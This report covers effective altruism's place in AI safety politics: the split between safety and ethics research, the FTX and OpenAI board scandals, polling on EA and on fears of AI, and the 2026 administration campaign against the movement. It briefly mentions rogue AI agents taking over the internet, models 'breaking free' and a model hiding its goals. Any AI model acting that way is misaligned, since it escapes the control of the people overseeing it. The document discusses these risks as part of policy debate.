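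The 83.1% figure covers only collaborations between authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as pure safety or pure ethics. It leaves out those they classed as mixed, who made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay on the same side. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, those rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations within one side, which gives 83.1% without counting any that involve a mixed author.

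On the other hand, a paper needed just one keyword from the other side to count as "mixed", and still only 9.5% did. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. The divide is real, but more researchers probably work near it than the headline figure suggests.

Silva and Oduro compared AI safety and AI ethics research and found that only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro interpret this using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought mistakes well-off white men for humanity as a whole. In their view, safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe if it would affect such men, but a bias if it affects Black people. Following Gebru and Torres, they blame this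 on the field's roots in eugenics.

Their definitions account for part of the gap. They classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics, as they acknowledge, and they did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper on preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to anyone. The counts also cannot show that eugenics is the cause. Only 5–7% of ethics papers focused on race each year, and ordinary specialisation could explain why safety researchers leave the subject to others.

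The most telling examples involve safety tools themselves. Several papers presented as ethics research found that efforts to detect toxic language, and to stop models from producing it, harm speakers of African American English. These failures should also concern anyone who wants to know whether developers can make an AI do what they intend.

Companies have also adopted the narrow definition. Most of the safety frameworks published by frontier labs list weapons, hacking and loss of control as dangers that call for extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro note two exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere, that also cover discrimination. Other companies may deal with discrimination under separate policies, but it doesn't trigger the same safeguards.

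Campos and Schiff think AI safety could learn from other social movements. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems and built mass movements. People who feared AI instead presented it as a technical problem and built an elite-led movement, which Campos and Schiff liken to the communities around nuclear safety and the open-source internet. Environmentalists can also measure their progress, for example by testing water or counting species. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related complaint that a technical community raised the alarm before it had a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety into political action.

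AI ethics researchers would be obvious partners in such a coalition. As Roytburg and Miller point out, both sides want to see inside opaque models, though one calls this transparency and the other interpretability. A tool that showed why a model rejected a loan application might also help show whether the model was hiding its goals.

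## What did FTX and the OpenAI board dispute do to the movement's reputation?

Two scandals a year apart, at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then at OpenAI, damaged effective altruism's reputation among people who already knew about it. They had little effect on its reputation with the general public, because very few Americans could say what it was before the scandals, and that number did not grow afterwards.

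People who have heard of EA seldom say they learned of it through a scandal. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports that members mostly come through friends, books, articles and blogs. In the months after FTX failed, interviewers asked university students what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary from June 2023, reports that only 13 of the 233 students who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or its founder. One reader objected that these questions would miss students who already knew the movement and now thought less of it.

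### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was the movement's most famous donor. When he was a student at MIT, MacAskill suggested to him that he could do a lot of good by earning a high salary and giving it away. Bankman-Fried went into finance, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017, and started a trading firm, Alameda Research, the same year. Effective altruists lent Alameda money and took many of its first jobs. Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019, was soon worth more than $20 billion on paper, and promised to give nearly all of it away. Gizmodo repeats his description of effective altruism as a way to "get filthy rich, for charity's sake".

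In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's old opponent and later housemate, ran it, and MacAskill was on the team. The fund had made about $100 million in grants by November, according to *Future Fund*, an entry in the movement's online encyclopedia.

AI was one of the FTX Future Fund's main interests. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AGI, and FTX paid $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety. Fortune (2022) reported a $15 million grant to Longview, whose website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. FTX and Alameda also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

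In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found much of it gone because FTX had secretly let Alameda use it. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's team resigned together, citing "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for the fund. They expected that many of its promised grants would not be paid. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors put the customers' losses at about $8 billion. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return nearly $27 million to FTX's creditors.

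### Did the movement's reasoning encourage the fraud?

The case against EA starts from its attitude to money. A second billion dollars adds little to a rich person's comfort but buys almost as many bednets as the first, so someone who earns to give has less reason than a selfish person to avoid large risks.

Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning very far. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so ten rounds raise it by 22%. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit within that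 view.

MacAskill replied on the day of the bankruptcy that the movement had always rejected doing harm for the sake of a greater good. He pointed to passages warning against it that he, Ord and Karnofsky had published before the collapse. Karnofsky had written two months earlier that trying to maximise anything is perilous. The fraud was also a disaster by utilitarian standards, since it ruined customers and wiped out one of the movement's two largest sources of money.

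Bankman-Fried's sincerity is also in doubt. In messages to a *Vox* reporter after the collapse, he suggested that his talk about ethics had been partly a front. Plenty of people commit fraud without any philosophy, and people who aren't effective altruists can also think that theft could serve a good cause. Within days of the bankruptcy, YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* asked 1,000 Americans whether stealing from one innocent person to help 100 others could be justified. A third said it sometimes or always could, and 48% said never.

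The reply shows that EA's leaders didn't endorse fraud, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. People who try to maximise expected good, and who see almost no limit to the good a donor's billions can do, lose some ordinary reasons for caution, and a few sentences about respecting rules may not restore them. The leaders' judgement is easier to fault than their philosophy. Several effective altruists left Alameda in 2018 over how Bankman-Fried ran it, and some of them warned prominent people in the movement about him. This doesn't show that those leaders knew about the later fraud, but they had reasons to be wary of him and still let him become the public face of giving.

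### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the verdict, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

The board had six members, and two of the four who voted to remove Sam Altman had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before helping start CSET. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat for Karnofsky, which he gave up in 2021.

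Because the board wouldn't explain itself, journalists and investors looked for its reasons in the directors' beliefs. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's handling of safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman had complained to her about it. During the crisis, the board asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'".

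The remark about the mission described the directors' legal position, even though it sounds fanatical. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its board had a duty to humanity, not to investors. Any director might have had to consider closing the company if it became dangerous.

The people involved have since given a more ordinary account of the dismissal. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never published the full report, and its new directors had reason to want the matter closed.

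Toner agreed that the problem was trust but blamed Altman. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that he had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. He had also, she said, given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, but in her account the directors' complaint was that they couldn't rely on what he told them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

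Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman by themselves, and the other two directors who voted to remove him, Sutskever and D'Angelo, had no known ties to the movement. Effective altruism may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to put the company at risk, but it doesn't explain the other two votes. By the time these accounts came out, many people in Silicon Valley had already concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed its most successful startup.

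### How many people have heard of it?

Estimates of how many people have heard of effective altruism depend on how carefully pollsters check. YouGov, a polling company, asked people whether they were familiar with it and reported in October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, that 22% said yes. Rethink Priorities, which has its own links to the movement, asks people to pick the terms they know from a long list, then asks those who pick "effective altruism" to explain it. Researchers grade the explanations by hand against two standards. A vague but broadly accurate answer meets the looser one, while the stricter one requires something only a person who had encountered the idea would be likely to write, such as a reference to Peter Singer.

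The checks matter because some people say they have heard of things they haven't. In 2025, 8% of Americans said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a name Rethink Priorities had made up. Many can also guess what "effective altruism" means from the name. The table adds figures from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a reply to YouGov, and from *Pulse 2024*, the first round of a regular survey.

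| When | Source | US sample | Say they know it | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Rethink Priorities | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| November 2022, after FTX failed | YouGov | 1,000 | 28% | – | – |
| October 2023, during the trial | YouGov | 1,000 | 22% | – | – |
| October 2023, during the trial | *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* | not given | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
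| July–September 2024, after the OpenAI dispute | *Pulse 2024* | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

Awareness probably fell less than the table suggests, but there is no sign that it rose after either scandal. The 2022 figures were too high even on the stricter standard, since 10% of the people who met it also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an extremely obscure term, and some had probably looked up the answer. Rethink Priorities planned further checks for its later surveys.

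Americans noticed the scandals much more than the movement. In November 2022, 59% told YouGov they had heard at least a little about FTX's bankruptcy. By 2025, about 20% recognised Bankman-Fried's name and 18% recognised Altman's, while MacAskill and Bostrom were recognised about as often as a made-up person. Most of those who knew about Bankman-Fried evidently had not connected him with effective altruism, or had forgotten the connection.

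People with more education are more likely to know about EA. In the 2022 survey, 11.7% of people with graduate degrees met the looser standard, against 3.7% of those who had stopped at high school. Among students, 2.8% met the stricter standard, which was close to the national average, but 4.1% did at the 50 top-ranked universities. In 2025, people who had attended certain elite universities were still more likely than other university-educated people to know about EA. The movement is therefore best known among people likely to become officials, journalists or researchers, so it has more reason to worry about its reputation than one would conclude from the national figures alone.

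### What people think of it

Most Americans like the idea of effective altruism when someone describes it to them. In November 2022, YouGov called it a philosophy of "using evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good possible", and 61% approved while 15% disapproved. Eleven months later, 67% approved. The question didn't mention Bankman-Fried in either poll, so it measured opinion of the idea, not of the people who promote it.

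In 2025, Rethink Priorities gave people who hadn't heard of effective altruism a fuller description of the movement, which named AI among its concerns. It estimated that 57% of such people would respond positively and 7% negatively. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Republicans were already the least favourable group, and 50% of them liked the description in 2025, compared with 67% of Democrats.

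Opinion among people who really know EA is more mixed. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who met the stricter standard were positive about it and 38% were negative. In 2025, 65–70% of those who knew of it were positive and 20–28% were negative, depending on the standard. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two surveys. A change would be hard to detect, because 1% of 5,600 people is 56, and a percentage based on so few could easily be wrong by 13 points in either direction.

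FTX seems to have hurt the movement's reputation. Among people who met the stricter standard in 2025, the average rating of EA was 4.4 from those who had also heard of FTX and 5.6 from those who had not. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow the news, so FTX may not account for the whole gap. No survey isolates the effect of the OpenAI dispute. Rethink Priorities' nearest surveys came six weeks before it and at least seven months after.

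Members reacted more strongly than the public. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities asked members to rate their satisfaction with the movement on a ten-point scale. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for before and after FTX's collapse, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% had become more satisfied. Average satisfaction was still about 7.5, but over 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders and public figures.

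There is much less evidence about people who know effective altruists without being one, such as technology workers, academics and policy staff. A Twitter poll that November, reported in *Public views of EA*, drew 1,203 replies. Those who knew what EA was split roughly evenly between positive, neutral and negative. The replies came from whoever saw the poll, so they can't represent any wider group, but they were far less favourable than the public's answers to YouGov. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One reader asked whether anyone planned to survey machine learning researchers and Bay Area technology workers, and an author knew of no such plans.

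### Fear of AI without effective altruism

Many more Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity than have heard of effective altruism. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned. Critics suspected that earlier questions in the poll had frightened people, so YouGov asked another 1,000 people without those questions and added the option to say that such an end was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* and a later YouGov report give the figures for 2024 and 2025.

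Other pollsters worded the question differently. Reuters/Ipsos asked about risks to humanity. Daily Sabah reports the results for 2023, and GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* apparently reports those for 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction, and Jain discusses the answers in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

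| When | Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
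| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos | "AI could risk the future of humankind" | 58% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI is very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The polls in the last two rows questioned different populations in different words, so they don't show that fear halved in eight months. Only the YouGov rows on the end of the human race are directly comparable. The *Politico* poll of September 2026, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), used yet another wording. People can also tell a pollster they are concerned about something without giving it much weight. In the April 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and AI ranked fifth of nine threats, behind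 nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. In 2026, only 6% of voters polled by The Argument named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Americans have more immediate worries about AI too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that June and July, found that 69% expected AI to harm privacy and 58% expected it to harm employment. It also found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among Republicans, 58% thought so. The survey had no question about extinction.

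Public fear of AI has not risen and fallen with EA's reputation. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center, while the FTX scandal was doing the movement the most harm. It was still 52% in June 2026. Fear of extinction did fall by ten percentage points between April 2023 and late 2024, a period that included Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction and the OpenAI dispute. But only about 3% of Americans could explain EA even loosely in October 2023, so even if all of them had stopped fearing extinction because of the scandals, that would explain only about three points of the drop.

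Concern about AI and support for effective altruism don't go together across political groups either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of Trump's voters thought AI could threaten humanity, against 60% of Biden's, yet Republicans like the idea of effective altruism less than Democrats do. Age shows this pattern less clearly, because people over 65 are both the least worried about extinction from AI and the least likely to have heard of EA. Young people also use AI more, and in April 2023 frequent users were much more likely to be concerned than people who never used it (63% against 37%).

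None of this rules out an indirect influence, because people can pick up an argument without learning who paid to spread it. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction made news around the world in May 2023, six months after FTX failed, and probably few readers knew that FTX had helped fund the centre.

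## Why did the Trump administration make effective altruism a target?

Few Americans know what effective altruism is, but technology investors had been fighting the movement since 2023, and Trump's officials took the idea of targeting it from them. The Pentagon first used this line of attack against Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over military contracts. It became the theme of a campaign that September, after the heads of the leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down.

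### The investors' quarrel

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a half-joking answer to effective altruism. Its followers think that technology and economic growth have done far more for humanity than caution has, and that people should therefore develop AI as fast as they can. They found a powerful ally in Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups.

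In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that compared AI's critics to the Baptists who favoured Prohibition because they thought drink was wicked, and the bootleggers who favoured it because they made money from the ban. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were companies that wanted rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October was angrier. It described slowing AI down as a form of murder, because AI would have saved lives, and treated "existential risk" as one of the slogans of a long campaign against technology.

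The quarrel reached the California legislature in 2024 with Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from both FTX and Open Philanthropy, and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI.

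Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Critics said it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and drive startups out of the state. But its supporters included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, so not all of them were effective altruists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large models when small ones could also be dangerous. Still, groups with EA money had sponsored the bill, and opponents of later bills could point to that.

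Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump in July, and the investors soon had allies in the White House. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes how David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, built the president's AI policy. Sacks wanted to move fast, remove regulations, and treat China as a bigger threat than any catastrophe. He left the White House after a year but now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and another of the podcast's hosts. When officials considered a 90-day government review of new models in 2026, Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI, and Trump weakened the plan.

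### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks accused the movement of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who made the "bait-and-switch" charge. She had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

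Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In China 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but only 39% did in the United States, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the same figures, but it also shows that Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as doubtful as Americans, while Indonesians (80%) and Thais (77%) were nearly as positive as the Chinese. Grants to think tanks in Washington are therefore unlikely to explain why people in rich countries are wary of AI.

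Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. Both points are good, but the donors did pay for much of the research and lobbying on catastrophic risk, and Sacks was right that a small number of people made that decision.

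### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, brought effective altruism into a dispute with Anthropic that had little to do with AGI. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might tamper with.

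In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Nolan and Forlini quote these words alongside the September attacks, but Hegseth used them almost seven months earlier, against one company. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism object to mass surveillance. By blaming the movement, Hegseth made a disagreement over contract terms sound like a test of loyalty.

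Anthropic challenged the decision in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

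### A week in September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and left the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

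The day after Coxon's warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that Coxon was correct. The warning might have faded if Coxon's former colleagues had disputed it. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The number was a personal guess, but his job made it hard to dismiss him as an outsider who didn't understand the technology.

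By Friday 11 September, members of Congress were urging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so they could act. That day's episode of *All-In* portrayed the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

The companies' leaders joined in on Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Washington time, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had signed a well-known open letter calling for a pause in 2023, but had since stayed out of the industry's joint calls to slow down. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m.

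Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Sacks was repeating Andreessen's bootlegger argument, but he had added a test. Anthropic met it at least partly on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

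The administration replied on Monday 14 September. The X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Under Secretary of Defence Emil Michael, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that America would remain "AI DOMINANT!" That afternoon the account posted a clip of Michael telling Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Nolan and Forlini, writing on 23 September, also quote him calling it "dangerous".

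Between those two posts, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference run by *All-In* and put the call on speaker. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said, according to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) adds that Trump thought the resistance to AI helped "political people" and perhaps China. Huang said predictions that AI would end the world were "not grounded in science", but he praised Coxon's courage and said companies should pause if they felt out of control. He also had a lot at stake, as Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day on fears of a slowdown.

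Trump continued the theme on his own network, Truth Social, where he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and promised to expose the idea that robots would be "marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). None of the company leaders had predicted this. In the same series of posts, Trump asked a better question, recorded in Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026), about why the heads of AI companies would want to be regulated. A cynic could answer that rules keep out competitors. Berkowitz suggests that the companies wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown, and Coxon's account offers a third possible reason, which is that researchers feel unable to stop alone.

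### Who ran the campaign?

In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Semafor, 17 September), Gold (2026) attributes the campaign to the administration itself and describes effective altruists as its chosen enemy. The most famous post did come from an official account and the office of a man who had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the winter.

Some of the material came from a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser's memo began to circulate there the week after the posts, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. In it, the adviser describes effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group that "built the AI-doom pipeline", and names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the network. The adviser accuses the movement of putting "foreigners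 over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without tying any of these directly to Amodei.

The memo is wrong about the movement's origins, since neither Amodei founded it. But the disagreement it identifies is real, because giving equal weight to everyone's wellbeing, as effective altruists do, conflicts with "America First." Effective altruists give abroad because their money saves more lives there, not because they put foreigners ahead of citizens.

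Anthropic's leaders deny the company's connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". But Anthropic's early staff and funders had many ties to the movement, as Scribner notes, and Karnofsky works there now. Critics can therefore point to the company's history, even if its leaders describe their own views accurately.

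Sources close to the administration gave Curi and Caputo more practical reasons for singling out Amodei. They said his politics and warnings made him an easy target before the midterm elections, and one senior official recalled advising against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Effective altruism was similarly easy to attack because its members are mostly young, left-leaning, highly educated men. Nolan and Forlini think Trump and his allies hoped to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

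Paid posts on social media attacked the same people. In November, the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, published an investigation in Model Republic titled *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles friendly to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The posts had been running for more than a year, so they were not simply part of the September campaign.

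### October and November

The administration never acted as if the danger were entirely a hoax. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials had been working with AI companies on secret safety measures. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a broad job that covers domestic technology and economic policy. Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of *All-In*, had been mentioned for the job, so the choice of an intelligence chief was a small defeat for the investors.

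Trump's language softened too. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

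He had said similar things before he took office. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports that during the 2024 campaign he worried that a deepfake could start a nuclear war, and concluded that "we have to take the lead over China". The weeks when he called AI risk a hoax look more like a departure from his usual view than a settled belief. His policy changed less than his tone, since he still opposed strict rules in November.

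### The administration's case

The argument about China is the hardest to answer, and Amodei concedes much of it in his essay. If American companies are six months ahead, they can slow down by four months and still lead by two. But if they slow down by eight, Chinese developers who never paused will be two months ahead, and the technology at the frontier will be no safer than before. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, unless authoritarian governments agree to slow down too.

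The argument applies less to measures that take little time, such as independent tests before release. It also depends on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody can control it, building it first is no advantage, which is why Mark Beall wanted America to win its race with China without losing control of AI.

Erwin makes the political version of the case in *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, written for the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform. The title is unfair, because Erwin quotes no effective altruist who wants China to win, and some of the fellows he complains about have worked on limiting China's access to American chips. The influencers in Model Republic's investigation, by contrast, were promoting chip sales to China.

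Erwin is more persuasive about growth. Electricity, cars and the internet all did some harm, he argues, and America became rich by managing the risks while it built. Licences and paperwork would raise prices for small businesses, and the largest AI companies could use them to keep out competitors. Trump calls AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", and AI companies' shares have held up the American stock market, so a sudden slowdown could hurt people who never think about AI. The comparison with earlier technologies works as long as people survive the accidents and learn from them, but the people who fear AGI think humanity might not survive a single accident.

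The third complaint is that unelected donors are shaping the law. This would be a fair complaint even if AI were as dangerous as the donors believe, because voters cannot remove a donor such as Moskovitz. Erwin says a fellow funded by effective altruists devised Senator Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers. A fellow they funded did work in the senator's office, but that doesn't settle who thought of the proposal.

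Some critics exaggerate how much the movement spends on AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) presents $5.9 billion as the amount it spent over six years trying to shape the debate about AI. That total, which comes from the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, also includes spending on left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grants in general. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $519 million to the field in 2024 and 2025 combined.

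The administration's allies are spending heavily as well. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund through which the AI industry opposes candidates who want stricter rules. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed another operation of over $100 million. Voters cannot remove Sacks or Andreessen either. The complaint about unelected influence is therefore a good argument for disclosure by everyone, but not for listening only to donors allied with the administration.

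### Was the slowdown coordinated?

On 29 October the Stanford Review published the most detailed version of the charge that effective altruists had planned the whole thing. Wang says they exploited events including Coxon's resignation, the July incident and the open letter. As evidence, Wang offers very different kinds of links, involving the letter's two organisers, Guidelight and Encode AI, and two members of Congress.

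| Link described by Wang | Type of evidence | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode AI | Documented funding | Donors worried about AGI help to pay for one of the letter's organisers |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25, and Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's fund | Past job | Hedley worked for an EA organisation, but FTX's money came in 2022, before Hedley arrived |
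| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Present role elsewhere | Coefficient pays the institute, which is not evidence that it pays Guidelight |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | Past job and shared acquaintance | Very little |
| Adler gave to a political fund financed mostly by a group that Anthropic finances | Adler's own donation | Adler and Anthropic support some of the same politics |
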